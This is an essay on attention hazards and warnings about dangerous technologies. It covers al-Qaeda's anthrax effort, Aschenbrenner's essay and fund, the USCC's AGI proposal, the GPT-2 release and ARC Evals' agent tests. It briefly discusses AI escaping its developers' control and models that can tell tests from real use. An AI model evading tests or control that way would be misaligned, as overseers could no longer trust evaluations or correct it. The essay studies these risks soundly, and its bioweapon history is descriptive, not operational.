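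This is a nearly pure example of Bostrom's attention hazard. The facts were in libraries, and public worry made them seem worth looking up. Pita and Gunaratna suggest that Zawahiri may have been thinking of William Cohen, the US defense secretary, who held up a five-pound bag of sugar on television in November 1997 and said that the same amount of anthrax, spread over Washington, would kill half the population. A photograph of Cohen's demonstration was allegedly found in Afghanistan.

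The message was private, so Zawahiri had no propaganda reason to credit Americans with the idea. But he was also trying to interest Atef in a project, and a weapon that the enemy feared was easier to propose. His claim that al-Qaeda had only just become aware of such weapons is also hard to believe. Pita and Gunaratna note that the structure al-Qaeda adopted in the early 1990s included a committee on weapons of mass destruction, and that bin Laden called acquiring them a religious duty in 1998. George Tenet, a former director of the CIA, traced al-Qaeda's interest to 1995, when the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo released the nerve agent sarin on the Tokyo subway.

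These accounts are compatible if al-Qaeda already wanted unconventional weapons and American warnings drew its leaders towards biological ones in particular. The evidence is one sentence in one message, which can't support much more than that. The warnings may have influenced which weapon al-Qaeda tried to make, and when, but it would probably have tried to make some unconventional weapon without them.

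Al-Qaeda's programme made little progress. Zawahiri and Atef started it in May 1999, gave it the code name "Yogurt" and budgeted between $2,000 and $4,000. Rauf claimed to have obtained information from a conference in Europe and visited a secure laboratory, but he could not get a dangerous strain of anthrax or a vaccine, and he complained about the lack of money. Zawahiri dismissed him in 2000. His replacement, Yazid Sufaat, a former Malaysian army captain with a bachelor's degree, worked at a laboratory in Kandahar until the American-led invasion of October 2001 forced al-Qaeda to abandon it. The Malaysian police arrested Sufaat that December.

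Pita and Gunaratna explain why the task was so much harder than Zawahiri expected. A group needs a virulent strain, a way to produce spores in quantity, equipment to refine them and an effective way to spread them, and each step requires different expertise. Aum Shinrikyo had plenty of money but released only a harmless vaccine strain. The claim in the American warnings that seems to have impressed Zawahiri most, that these weapons were easy to make, was therefore the least accurate. If Cohen and others had emphasised how difficult the work was, they could still have argued for better defences while giving al-Qaeda less encouragement.

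The invasion cut the programme short, so its failures don't show that it was harmless. A US commission concluded in 2005 that it had been further ahead than intelligence agencies had estimated. *Al-Qaeda and WMD Terrorism* (Harmouch, 2026) describes American forces' finds in Afghanistan, including laboratories, videotapes of experiments, and plans for producing mustard gas and nerve agents. Public alarm about biological weapons had encouraged al-Qaeda but hadn't led intelligence agencies to a good estimate of what it was doing. The alarm still had some value as a warning, since the US military began vaccinating its troops against anthrax in 1998. Malaysia released Sufaat in 2008, and an American drone strike killed Zawahiri in 2022, but Harmouch asks whether the worst case has returned.

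### *Situational Awareness* and its fund

Leopold Aschenbrenner joined OpenAI in 2023 to work on controlling AI systems more intelligent than people, and lost his job there in 2024. That June he published *Situational Awareness*, a 165-page essay that, like Einstein's letter, predicted a dangerous technology from early results. He extrapolated the growth in computing power and the improvement in algorithms between OpenAI's GPT-2 and GPT-4. According to a summary by the brokerage firm Interactive Brokers, he argued that AI could do the work of AI researchers by about 2027 and then begin to improve itself, which would greatly shorten the time to AGI.

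He expected superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, to give its owners a decisive military advantage, "perhaps comparable only with nuclear weapons". So his essay warned about AI and also argued that the United States should build it faster than China. He expected the US government to take charge of the work within a few years. He wanted laboratories to guard their secrets from China, and he wanted the United States to build a lead large enough that it could give up some of it to work on safety.

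He also founded an investment firm with the same name as the essay. According to *Situational Awareness LP* (2026), a study of the firm's regulatory filings, its main US fund made its first sale to investors in November 2024. The firm's anchor investors were Patrick and John Collison, the founders of the payments company Stripe, and the technology investors Nat Friedman and Daniel Gross.

A profile in the business magazine *Fortune* put the fund at $1.5 billion in October 2025 and described Aschenbrenner's influence as reaching from Silicon Valley to Washington (Goldman, 2025). *Fortune* (2026) inferred from the fund's holdings that he expected electricity and computing power to be the real bottlenecks. The fund's largest disclosed position was in Bloom Energy, a fuel cell maker.

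The fund nearly collapsed in July 2026. Roytburg (2026), in *The power couple of AI is getting married in Carmel*, reports that it had grown to $45 billion and borrowed three to four dollars for every dollar of its own. When traders began to doubt that spending on AI infrastructure would pay off, memory-chip shares fell by about 30% and banks demanded more collateral. Aschenbrenner sold most of his public holdings to the investment firm Citadel for more than 10% below market value. About $10 billion remained, including a stake in Anthropic. In August, Parmar, Doherty and White (2026), in *SEC subpoenas Wall Street banks over Situational Awareness*, reported that the US securities regulator had subpoenaed major banks for information about the fund.

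The fund was buying again by the end of September. Hedgeweek's *Situational Awareness rebuilt AI exposure ahead of October selloff* lists a holding of more than $440 million in SharonAI, a cloud-computing company whose shares fell 58% in October, though the fund may have sold before then. In November, Hedgeweek's *Aschenbrenner plots Situational Awareness relaunch* reported that Aschenbrenner was considering new borrowing and fundraising, and estimated the Anthropic stake at $5 billion. It put the fund's size before the crisis at "more than $20bn", but Roytburg's figures for July, a 67% loss that left $10 billion, imply closer to $30 billion at the start of the month.

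These sums show that a warning can attract a lot of money, but not that the money sped up AI proportionally. A fund that buys shares on the stock market pays the previous owner, and the company benefits only if a higher share price makes it easier to raise money later. Many other investors were buying AI shares in these years, and they would probably have bought much of what Aschenbrenner bought. His essay clearly changed who managed the money, but its effect on how many data centres companies built is much harder to determine.

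### The call for a Manhattan Project

Five months after the essay, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC), which advises Congress, made a similar proposal. Congress created the commission in 2000, and one of its members, Mike Kuiken, said in ChinaTalk's *The China Commission's Report* that its purpose was to watch both China and the executive branch. The first recommendation in the USCC's *2024 Report to Congress* (2024) was that Congress fund "a Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. The commission wanted leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies to get long-term contracts, and the defense secretary to give AI-related items a "DX Rating", the highest priority in the federal system for allocating supplies to national defence. All 12 members voted for the report.

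The evidence for a race was weak. One commissioner, Jacob Helberg, told Reuters that China was racing towards AGI, but the full report, which ran to nearly 800 pages, mentioned AGI only when recommending that the United States pursue it. It described China's wish to lead in AI, which is not the same as racing towards AGI. The case fairly closely resembles the missile gap, except that the US Air Force had been trying to count missiles.

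It is also unclear whether Aschenbrenner's essay led to the recommendation. The timing fits, and the two proposals have a lot in common. But the commission had held its own hearing on competition in emerging technologies, and the rivalry was already well under way. The United States had restricted exports of advanced chips to China in October 2022, 20 months before the essay appeared.

The commission soon turned to other priorities. The USCC's *Comprehensive List of the Commission's 2025 Recommendations* (2025) opens with a proposal for a single agency to enforce export controls and sanctions. Breaking Defense's *Congress should establish, fund new quantum tech initiative to beat China* (2025) reported that the commission also wanted a large quantum technology programme. The commission's 2026 report, published on November 18, made 30 recommendations, and Radio Free Asia's *美国会对华年度报告出炉* (2026)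 identified AI, chips and data security as its main themes. In late 2026, private companies still ran the leading American AI projects.

### How China responded

There is little public evidence of how Chinese officials read either document. The state-run *China Daily* attacked the commission's report within days, in *US report on China slammed* (Xu and Yang, 2024). The article began with the report's proposals on trade, industry and consumer products, and quoted experts who thought the report made Washington look weak and defensive. A newspaper's response to a hostile report is poor evidence of what the leadership privately concluded about AGI.

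China's actions are more informative, and they do not look like a response to a signal that a race had begun. A 2017 government plan had already set the goal of leading the world in AI by 2030, with an industry worth a trillion yuan, which suggests ordinary industrial ambition. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* argues that Chinese developers are competing along other lines of progress, partly because of constraints on their industry and partly because of Beijing's priorities. The commission's own researchers reached a similar view in the USCC's *Two Loops* (2026), which repeats the 2024 definition of AGI but describes a Chinese strategy of putting AI to work in factories and collecting the resulting data. Since open models reduce the computing power needed for this, the paper warns that American controls on training chips may not prevent China from gaining an advantage.

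The American warnings have not visibly caused a Chinese crash programme in AI. They may have caused a secret one, or made Chinese leaders less willing to trust American proposals for restraint, but either effect would be hard to detect from outside. Chip controls, commercial competition and China's earlier plans can explain most of China's visible AI activity.

### Whether a state that believes the warnings should race

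In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that racing to superintelligence is self-defeating. They assume for the sake of argument that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this and care most about their own survival. They then examine what a race would be like under these assumptions.

An AI race could start a war before anyone finished it. A decisive advantage over a nuclear power must include the ability to prevent it from retaliating, so China or Russia would see an American project as a threat to its existence and might attack the data centres first. If rivals could steal the results, they would keep up and the United States would gain little from racing, but if they couldn't, they would be more tempted to attack. The United States could avoid this danger if its rivals didn't understand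 what was at stake, but then it would have no reason to race. A project of this size would also be hard to hide. Rivals might hold back because they thought they could win, but the race would then be so close that nobody had time for safety.

If AI could give one state a decisive advantage, losing control of it would also be more dangerous, because an AI that could defeat a great power's armed forces could defeat those of the state that built it too. For one state to get that far ahead, its AI would probably have to improve very quickly, leaving little time to develop ways of controlling it. Even if control succeeded, the few people in charge would have the same overwhelming advantage over their fellow citizens. Katzke and Futerman think an American victory could end liberal democracy, which Aschenbrenner wanted such a victory to protect.

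They conclude that the two states face a trust dilemma, in which each would prefer to hold back if the other did. Their illustrative payoffs are below, with the American payoff first.

| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **US holds back** | 10, 10 | 0, 2 |
| **US races** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the United States thinks China will hold back with probability p, holding back is worth 10p on average and racing is worth 2p + (1 − p), or 1 + p. Holding back is better when p is more than 1/9, or about 11%. This is why Katzke and Futerman think inspections need not be perfect.

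The result depends heavily on how bad winning would be. If racing alone were worth 9 instead of 2, the United States would need to be 50% confident that China would hold back. If it were worth more than 10, racing would be better whatever China did, and the trust dilemma would become a prisoner's dilemma. Another example in the paper is much less favourable to restraint. The United States sees a 10% chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and a 20% chance that China will build it if the United States does not. It considers these two outcomes equally bad, so it races, and would hold back only if it were at least 90% confident that China would too. Adding the risks of war and of a domestic seizure of power could reverse this, but someone has to estimate those risks, and governments tend to be optimistic about their own projects.

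Supporters of an American project reject this step of the argument. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has called for democracies to use AI to achieve "robust military superiority", which makes sense only if democracies can win safely enough to benefit. Aschenbrenner also doubted that a treaty would last, because a state that broke it could gain a decisive lead within months. Katzke and Futerman reply that no state that understood the danger would want to break the treaty. But a treaty is most necessary when some leaders don't believe in the danger, and those leaders are the most likely to break it.

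Verification is another weak point. Katzke and Futerman expect that inspectors could distinguish a superintelligence project from civilian AI, because it would need the very largest data centres and would not yet be part of the economy. They concede that this would become harder if developers could spread training across many sites or use much less computing power. It is already hard because the companies closest to superintelligence are training commercial products, so a government would have trouble showing which purpose its largest data centres served.

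A government could also reject the assumption of a decisive advantage. Katzke and Futerman acknowledge that if AI improves gradually, rivals can keep up, and a state may gain more by spreading AI through its economy than by building it first. Their argument applies only weakly to a government that wants better AI for these ordinary reasons. It applies much more directly to the commission's proposal, because the commission defined AGI as surpassing "the sharpest human minds at every task", which is close to what Katzke and Futerman mean by superintelligence.

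## GPT-2 in 2019: a language model held back as too dangerous

OpenAI's warning about GPT-2 concerned a model it had already trained, whereas Aschenbrenner and the USCC warned five years later about an AI that nobody had yet built. On February 14, 2019, OpenAI announced that GPT-2 could write coherent paragraphs on many subjects, and that it would not release the full version because people might use it to do harm. According to Axios' *Keeping AI away from the bad guys*, this was the first known case of a major research organisation keeping AI work secret for safety reasons. Other researchers quickly accused OpenAI of seeking publicity, and critics repeated the charge in 2026 when Anthropic restricted access to the far more capable Claude Mythos Preview.

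### What OpenAI had built, and what it feared

OpenAI trained GPT-2 to predict the next word in a text, using 40 gigabytes of writing from 8 million web pages. The full model had 1.5 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training, more than ten times as many as its predecessor. A user typed an opening and GPT-2 continued it. Given two sentences about scientists finding English-speaking unicorns in the Andes, it produced a story in which a fictional Dr. Jorge Pérez of the University of La Paz explored the valley. Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI intern, wrote in KDnuggets' *OpenAI's GPT-2* (2019) that the story shocked him, recalling that in 2016 he had searched his own dialogue model's output for a single plausible sentence.

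OpenAI was fairly frank about GPT-2's faults in its announcement, *Better language models and their implications* (2019). It said it had picked the samples by hand. On familiar topics such as Brexit, the model produced reasonable text about half the time, and it sometimes described fires burning under water.

OpenAI feared that people would use GPT-2 to write fake news, impersonate others, and automate abusive posts, spam and phishing. It published a research paper and a version with about a twelfth of the parameters, but withheld the full model, the dataset and the training code. It called this an experiment and admitted that it wasn't sure the decision was right. It acknowledged that some researchers could reproduce the model, and that withholding it would only limit who could do so at first and give the field time to discuss the consequences.

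*The Artefacts of Intelligence*, Shevlane's Oxford thesis based on 42 interviews, gives the best account of how OpenAI reached this decision. A senior staff member, whom Shevlane calls Cameron, described generating fake news about Brexit on a laptop in an airport and posting it for increasingly worried colleagues. Cameron also gave two reasons that depended less on how dangerous GPT-2 was. OpenAI expected much more powerful models within about five years, and wanted researchers to change their publishing habits before then. A rival's progress also helped to prompt the warning. OpenAI had noticed a January 2019 Google blog post that listed "generating realistic, long articles" among the exciting uses of a related model. Cameron expected Google to publish in the usual way, and wanted OpenAI to shape the discussion first.

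### Nine months of testing

OpenAI released a model with 355 million parameters in May, one with 774 million in August and the full model in November. Meanwhile, it gave outside researchers access to the larger versions so they could study the risks.

At Cornell University, Sarah Kreps and Miles McCain tested whether readers believed text written by GPT-2. They gave the model the opening of a *New York Times* article and picked the most readable continuations. OpenAI reported in August that 72% of readers in one group found the results credible, compared with 83% for real articles. Because picking the best samples favors the model, Kreps and McCain ran a second study in which software removed obvious failures and nobody chose among the rest. Readers rated the credibility of text from the 355-million-parameter model at 6.07 out of 10, the 774-million-parameter model at 6.72 and the full model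 at 6.91. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) reports that many readers noticed inaccuracies but explained them away because the story seemed plausible.

OpenAI treated the small difference between the two largest models as a reason to release the full one. This argument was reasonable for the final release but weaker for the staged release as a whole. In August, OpenAI had said that Cornell's first results made it more cautious about releasing language models, but it released the 774-million-parameter model in the same post.

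OpenAI's best detector recognised text from the full model with about 95% accuracy, which is too low for a website where machine-written text is rare. Suppose one post in 100 is machine-written and the detector misjudges 5% of posts of either kind. Out of 10,000 posts, it would correctly flag 95 machine-written ones and wrongly flag 495 human ones, so about five in six flagged posts would be human-written. OpenAI estimated that a working system would need 99.9% to 99.99% accuracy. Forgers could also make detection harder by training GPT-2 further on the kind of text they wanted to imitate. When OpenAI tried this with Amazon reviews, an earlier detector's accuracy fell to 76%.

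GPT-2 could produce harmful text. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies trained versions of it to write propaganda for white supremacists, jihadists, Marxists and anarchists. But OpenAI found no strong evidence that anyone was misusing it. Its staff watched forums where people had previously organised disinformation and hate campaigns, and saw some talk of misusing GPT-2 but no working tools. The people discussing this seemed to know little about machine learning, and their interest had declined by mid-May.

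Solaiman and colleagues attributed this talk to the media attention that followed the February announcement. It was a mild case of the attention hazard that Zawahiri's message illustrates, though nobody in the forums appears to have acted on the idea. The monitoring could easily miss governments and sophisticated criminals, because they don't usually plan in public forums. OpenAI knew that several governments had experimented with language models, though not necessarily for harmful purposes.

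### Two students and $50,000

Connor Leahy, an undergraduate in Munich, made the first well-known attempt to reproduce the full model, which he described in *Replicating GPT2–1.5B* (Leahy, 2019). The work took about 200 hours and cost him €600 to €800, with Google supplying most of the computing power free. He planned to release his model on July 1 unless someone gave him a convincing reason not to. After talking to OpenAI and other researchers, he kept it private. His own tests, discussed in an *Addendum*, showed that it was weaker than the original.

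In August, two master's students at Brown University, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, released a full-sized copy. *OpenGPT-2* estimated the cost of training at $50,000 in cloud computing, which Google again provided. The students had never worked on language models before. They adapted code from Grover, other researchers' system for generating and detecting fake news, and their model performed about as well as GPT-2 on most of the datasets they tried. They argued that withholding the model was pointless if so many people could copy it, and that defenders needed large models to detect machine-written text.

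Withholding GPT-2 therefore delayed the public's ability to download a comparable model by about six months. The delay might have been shorter if Leahy had not changed his mind. It was probably shorter for a determined organisation with money, since by August OpenAI had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated the model. It was longest for people with little money or skill, and OpenAI's monitoring suggested that they were not close to doing much harm.

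The students said they copied the model because OpenAI had not released it. They also had to recreate its withheld dataset, and they published their version as OpenWebText. Brown University's *Four years later, AI language dataset created by Brown graduate students* (2023) reported new interest in the dataset after chatbots became popular. This is a small but well-documented case in which withholding something led others to create a public substitute.

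### Publicity or rehearsal

François Chollet, creator of the machine-learning library Keras, was among those who called the announcement a publicity stunt, according to VentureBeat. Anima Anandkumar, a Caltech professor and a director of machine-learning research at the chipmaker Nvidia, called it "Malicious BS". She told The Verge, in an article reposted by The Lowdown Blog (2019), that closed research put academics at a big disadvantage. The day after the announcement, Howard (2019) reported in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* that academics who worked on language were complaining that the model was nothing special and that OpenAI had no reason to withhold it except to attract the media. These complaints don't fit well with Anandkumar's, because losing access to an unremarkable model would not have put academics at much of a disadvantage.

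The best evidence for the view that OpenAI withheld GPT-2 for publicity is that it gave a few journalists access before the announcement, when most researchers had no way to check its claims. EFF, a digital rights group, complained that this produced headlines such as "Brace for the robot apocalypse". According to The Next Web, Yann LeCun, Facebook's chief AI scientist, joked that every new human could also spread fake news and asked whether people should stop making babies.

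Miles Brundage and Jack Clark, who worked on policy at OpenAI and helped write the announcement, saw it as practice for more dangerous models. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, many specialists in AI policy welcomed the attempt to develop norms for publication even if GPT-2 itself was not especially risky. The legal scholar Rebecca Crootof, who had commented on a draft of the announcement, wrote in Lawfare that OpenAI had modelled one way of publishing responsibly. In the magazine The Gradient, *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model* defended the decision, arguing that developers ought to consider how people might misuse their work. The magazine also published Hugh Zhang's case for release, in which he predicted that people would learn to distrust text as they had learned to distrust photographs.

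OpenAI's earlier statements support the second reading. Its 2018 charter said that safety concerns would reduce what it published, and that year some of its staff helped write a report on malicious uses of AI that discussed whether researchers should delay publishing some papers. But a laboratory that wants to start a public debate also needs publicity, so the two motives are hard to separate. As Shevlane points out, OpenAI could hardly call its model dangerous without seeming to claim credit for a breakthrough.

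In 2025, OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* described its approach to GPT-2 as "outsized caution" and linked it to an old belief that AGI would arrive suddenly. Brundage, who had left OpenAI by then, denied that this belief had played any part. He said OpenAI had released the model in steps and shared lessons at each one, much as it claimed to do now. He wrote on X that the new account seemed to require overwhelming evidence of imminent danger before anyone could act on a concern (Nolan, 2025, *OpenAI's ex-policy lead accuses the company of 'rewriting' its AI safety history*).

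Altman's *Our principles* (April 2026) called the fear about GPT-2 "a misplaced worry" that had led OpenAI to discover iterative deployment, its policy of releasing systems gradually and learning from how people use them. He wrote this less than three weeks after Anthropic's Mythos announcement, when he had a commercial reason to make withheld models sound less frightening. According to QOSHE's *Why AI companies want you to be afraid of them* (2026), a copy of a BBC article, Anthropic's Dario Amodei was an executive at OpenAI during the GPT-2 episode.

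Altman was probably right about GPT-2. The full model has been public since November 2019, and the flood of fake news that OpenAI feared did not follow. But nobody could be sure of that in February 2019. OpenAI also learned little from the episode about how people would misuse later models. After two years of selling access to GPT-2's successors, it reported that misuse often took different forms from those it had feared most.

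### What the publicity changed

MIT Technology Review wrote in *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019) that GPT-2 had "catapulted" OpenAI into the public eye. A new language model with good benchmark scores would probably have interested the technology press anyway, but according to CSET, the decision to withhold GPT-2 attracted more attention than the text it produced.

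Some documented cases also suggest that the warning made other developers more cautious. The Grover team and Hugging Face, a company that builds language software, explicitly adopted similar staged releases, and OpenAI noted that the start-up AI21 Labs released only a small version of its own text generator. Leahy's decision to keep his model private is the clearest individual case, because he explained it himself.

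It is harder to show that the warning made rivals build bigger models. Nvidia trained a version of GPT-2 with 8.3 billion parameters by August 2019, and other groups had released models larger than OpenAI's by November. These groups certainly learned from GPT-2, but they could have learned the same things from the research paper without the warning. The paper reported the results and the model's size, and OpenAI predicted in its announcement that more computing power would improve the results further. Google was already working on similar models. A few laboratories may have moved faster because of the headlines, but that is only an inference from the dates.

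The same caution applies to Microsoft's $1 billion investment in OpenAI, which came in July 2019, five months after the announcement. Altman had reportedly pitched the company to Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, a year before the investment. In June 2019, Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, wrote to Nadella and Bill Gates that he was "very, very worried" about how far Microsoft had fallen behind Google in training large models. The email, which became public in the US government's antitrust case against Google, suggests that Google's lead was a major reason for the investment. GPT-2 may have made OpenAI look like a better partner, but Microsoft could have asked for a private demonstration, so the public warning probably added little to what it knew.

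OpenAI's next model, GPT-3, was never available to download. Customers paid to use it through an online interface, and Microsoft got exclusive access to the model itself, as Tech Policy Press explained. Willison (2025) quoted OpenAI's chief operating officer describing a planned open language model as the company's first since GPT-2. OpenAI had first withheld a model as a safety experiment, and the practice later became part of its business. The experiment may have made this change easier to defend, though OpenAI would have had good commercial reasons to keep GPT-3 closed anyway.

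In an October 2022 email to OpenAI's board, Altman proposed releasing a model about as capable as GPT-3 that people could run on their own computers. He thought this would discourage others from releasing similar models and make it "harder for new efforts to get funded" (quoted in Willison, 2026, after the email emerged in Elon Musk's lawsuit). If he was right, withholding a model can leave room for new competitors, as it did on a small scale for the students at Brown. There is no sign that OpenAI considered this in 2019.

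## The 2023 decision to publish tests of AI agents

In 2023 ARC Evals, the nonprofit that later became METR, had to decide how much to publish of what it had learned from testing other companies' models, whereas OpenAI's decision in 2019 had been whether to release a model of its own. The tests were of language-model agents, programs that let a language model plan, use tools and respond to the results so that it can carry out a whole task instead of answering one question. A detailed account of where these agents succeeded and failed would help governments and companies judge the danger, but it would also show developers what to fix.

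An earlier, much shorter account of ARC Evals' tests, in OpenAI's March 2023 system card for GPT-4, inspired the agent program Auto-GPT, according to its creator, Toran Bruce Richards. ARC Evals acknowledged this in *Managing risks of our own work* in August 2023, but thought that someone would probably have built a similar program soon anyway, since LangChain, another agent toolkit, had appeared earlier and independently. Richards's statement is unusually good evidence that a test of a dangerous ability can prompt development, because few people who act on a published finding say so. It is much weaker evidence of harm, because Auto-GPT became popular before it worked well.

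ARC Evals published its own report on August 1, 2023, after cutting the complete transcripts of the agents' runs and the more detailed discussion of their strengths and weaknesses. It offered to share some of this material with laboratories, policymakers and other safety researchers. For each task, the report gave the number of agents that had succeeded, which made it harder to tell whose model was best. ARC Evals staff guessed that publishing more would reduce risk overall, but some reviewers of a draft had serious concerns, so the staff made the cuts as a precaution.

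METR set itself a fairly permissive standard. On its *Catastrophic Risk Oversight Committee* page, it acknowledges that full details of its methods could help people develop harmful capabilities. It accepts such risks only if they bring commensurate benefits and are small compared with the risks that AI developers impose. If developers are taking enormous risks, this standard can allow METR to take large ones. METR also became less cautious over time. In March 2024, Megan Kinniment and Beth Barnes announced a public set of its resources for testing how well models act on their own.

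### Christiano's case for publishing more

Paul Christiano ran the Alignment Research Center, the parent organisation of ARC Evals, and had helped set up ARC Evals. He wrote *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities* in July 2023 at the team's request, speaking only for himself. He wanted ARC Evals to publish its tasks, its results and its observations about what agents did well and badly. He also supported publishing small improvements to the agents' design when these were hard to separate from the results.

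Christiano first argued that a company that underestimates its model will protect it too lightly, because the security a model needs depends on how much harm a thief could do with it. Even a careful company can underestimate its model, for instance by assuming that it can't tell a test from real use. Christiano also expected dangerous capabilities to be a major driver of government policy, unless a serious accident came first. He thought clear evidence would make reckless positions harder to defend in public.

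He then argued that the same information would do much less to speed up AI.

- The people most eager to build bigger models were already pushing hard enough to run short of chips, money and trained scientists, so making more people eager would add progressively less.
- Developers worked with the models every day and already had a good sense of what they could do. Published results mostly informed outsiders.
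- Recent progress had come mainly from scale and efficiency, which didn't require a detailed picture of a model's limitations.
- Useful tricks tended to appear several times independently. People outside OpenAI discovered chain of thought, in which a model writes out its reasoning before answering, more than once within two months of GPT-3's release.

Christiano thought that a realistic improvement in understanding could cut the risk from AI by tens of percent. His "wild guess" was that the benefits of sharing information were 5 to 10 times the harm from acceleration. If better understanding cut the risk by 20%, the harm from acceleration would be equivalent to raising it by 2% to 4%. A single report would account for only a small part of either figure. He would have to be wrong by a factor of at least five before publishing did more harm than good, but nobody had measured either quantity,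 and errors that large are common in such guesses.

### The overhang argument

Christiano put the harm so low partly because he expected slower progress later to make up some of the lost time. Companies in 2023 were spending billions of dollars on larger language models. If they spent only millions on turning those models into agents, he argued, easy improvements would pile up like "dry tinder", creating what this debate calls an overhang, and a modest investment later could set off a sudden jump in what AI could do. Investing in agents early would use up those improvements while the underlying models were still weak, leaving developers with only the harder ones later.

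He guessed that speeding up AI by one day through better agents would slow later progress by half a day, and he was sympathetic to estimates from 0 to 0.9 days. He also guessed that a day when AI systems are very powerful is worth about twice as much as a day in 2023, and in many cases much more. By then, more people would be working on safety, they could study failures in systems like the ones that worried them, and governments would be paying attention.

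Let g be the fraction of a lost day that is regained later, and v the value of a later day, measured in present days. Speeding up by one day loses 1 and returns gv, so the net effect is gv − 1. With Christiano's figures, g = 0.5 and v = 2, the net effect is zero. The table varies both g and v.

| Time given back later (g) | Later day worth 1 | Later day worth 1.5 | Later day worth 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
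| 0 | −1.00 | −1.00 | −1.00 |
| 0.25 | −0.75 | −0.63 | −0.50 |
| 0.5 | −0.50 | −0.25 | 0 |
| 0.75 | −0.25 | +0.13 | +0.50 |
| 0.9 | −0.10 | +0.35 | +0.80 |

Acceleration breaks even when g equals 1/v. If later time is worth no more than present time, acceleration is a loss anywhere in Christiano's range. If later time is worth 1.5 times as much, two-thirds of the lost day must be regained to break even, and if it is worth twice as much, half must be. Christiano called the half-day trade "probably" positive, which is right only if a later day is worth more than two present ones. He believed this about policy work, where he thought one extra day in 2023 was much better than two a few years earlier, and he expected several more doublings. If a later day were worth four present ones, regaining a quarter of a day would be enough to break even.

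Dangerous AI still arrives sooner in every row of the table. With g at 0.5, it arrives half a day sooner. The trade breaks even there only on the assumption that people use the later time better.

The overhang argument also applies less widely than it first appears to. Christiano noted that speeding up everything by a day must bring powerful AI exactly one day closer, so the give-back has to average zero across all the inputs to AI. Neglected inputs, such as agent design in 2023, have an above-average give-back because others will rush into them later. He put the give-back for improvements in the quantity and quality of computing hardware well below zero. If g is −0.2 and later time is worth twice as much as time now, gaining a day now is as bad as losing 1.4 days of present time. On this argument, a warning could therefore be harmless if it leads people to write better agent software, but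 not if it leads them to build more chip factories.

This matters for his estimate that benefits were 5 to 10 times costs, because the give-back was one of his reasons for thinking the costs were small. If the give-back is 0.4 for AI investment in general and later time is worth double, the net loss from a day's acceleration is a fifth of a day. If the give-back is actually zero, the loss is a full day, five times as large, and a benefit-to-cost ratio of 5 falls to 1. Christiano didn't say how much of his estimate depended on the give-back, and his other reasons don't depend on it.

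He thought the world would have been safer if humanity had trained GPT-4 in 2012 for $250 million, with more researchers and worse computers, because spending could not have grown much further and later progress would have been slower and easier to regulate. But he was less confident about accelerating AI in 2023 and thought it harmful on balance, since society had begun to prepare and would make good use of extra time. He still favoured publishing because he thought the information was worth the acceleration.

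Some readers thought early investment would have the opposite effect. They argued that people who spent 2023 learning to build agents would be better at it in 2025, with stronger models to work with, so early gains might lead to further gains later. Christiano had heard this argument before and thought that theory and the previous ten years of AI both suggested otherwise, though he admitted he had not worked it through.

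### Cotra's survey and the unilateralist's curse

Christiano agreed that a small group shouldn't act against a consensus that its action is dangerous. He believed most safety researchers were on his side, and said he would become more sceptical if he learned otherwise. A survey soon tested this belief on a closely related plan. Ajeya Cotra, a senior programme officer at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, wanted to fund researchers to measure what systems built from language models could do in the real world. She expected the work to bring superhuman AI sooner, but thought the benefits would outweigh this, because good measurements could convince people that little time was left, if that was true, and could support rules that required stronger precautions as capabilities grew.

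She was worried about the unilateralist's curse. When any one of several people can take an action alone, the person who takes it tends to be the one with the most optimistic estimate of its value. Harmful actions therefore happen too often, even if everyone is sincere and well informed. Suppose five organisations could each publish something harmful, and each has an independent 20% chance of wrongly judging it beneficial. The chance that at least one publishes is 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%. If they published only when at least three of the five were in favour, the chance would be about 6%.

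Cotra therefore wrote to 47 relatively senior people who had worked full-time on catastrophic risks from AI for several years, and asked whether her plan would do more good than harm. Of the 30 who replied, 11 were positive, 14 leaned positive, four had no idea and one leaned negative. Their first instincts had been less favourable, as 16 had liked the plan immediately and 11 had felt torn or thought the matter complicated. Those who let her publish their names included Christiano, Nick Bostrom and Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic.

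Even if all 17 people who didn't reply had been opposed, 25 of the 47 would still have been in favour, so the low response rate is a smaller problem than how Cotra chose and approached the respondents. A critic on the EA Forum argued that an independent party should have designed and run the survey, because Cotra had a lot of influence over funding in the field. She had picked the 47 people herself, her message opened by saying what she wanted to launch, and the replies were not anonymous. Some respondents may have hoped for a future grant from Open Philanthropy, or at least not wanted to annoy it. Cotra was also married to Christiano, so she made ARC Evals ineligible for the money.

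A vote protects against the curse only if the voters make different mistakes. If all five organisations in the example above had learned the same wrong argument from the same essay, a majority vote would not have helped. Cotra had tried to include different schools of thought, and 25 of the 30 respondents rated their own views as largely independent. But many of the respondents knew each other, and Christiano's essay had been circulating for weeks.

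Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute answered "no idea" and wrote that he doubted anyone had a "workable plan for reacting to the realization that dangerous capabilities are upon us". He thought there was a good chance that tests would miss the real problems and give a false sense of security. If tests did reveal danger, he expected developers either to carry on anyway or to realise they had to slow down and find a different way to build AI. He would have preferred to work on hard limits straight away. He could imagine tests helping to set and enforce such limits, but did not expect people to use them that way.

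Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, leaned positive as long as the experiments were small. Spending $5 million to train frontier language models on a wide variety of game environments seemed bad to him, because it would directly advance the agents that the grants were supposed to measure. He thought experiments costing less than $1 million were probably fine. Jonathan Uesato, another respondent, supported the plan but was even more confident about tests of dangerous capabilities, which he thought were easier to interpret and less closely tied to making AI generally better. Cotra was asking about measurements of general ability, for which the risk of acceleration is greater.

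### Agents since 2023

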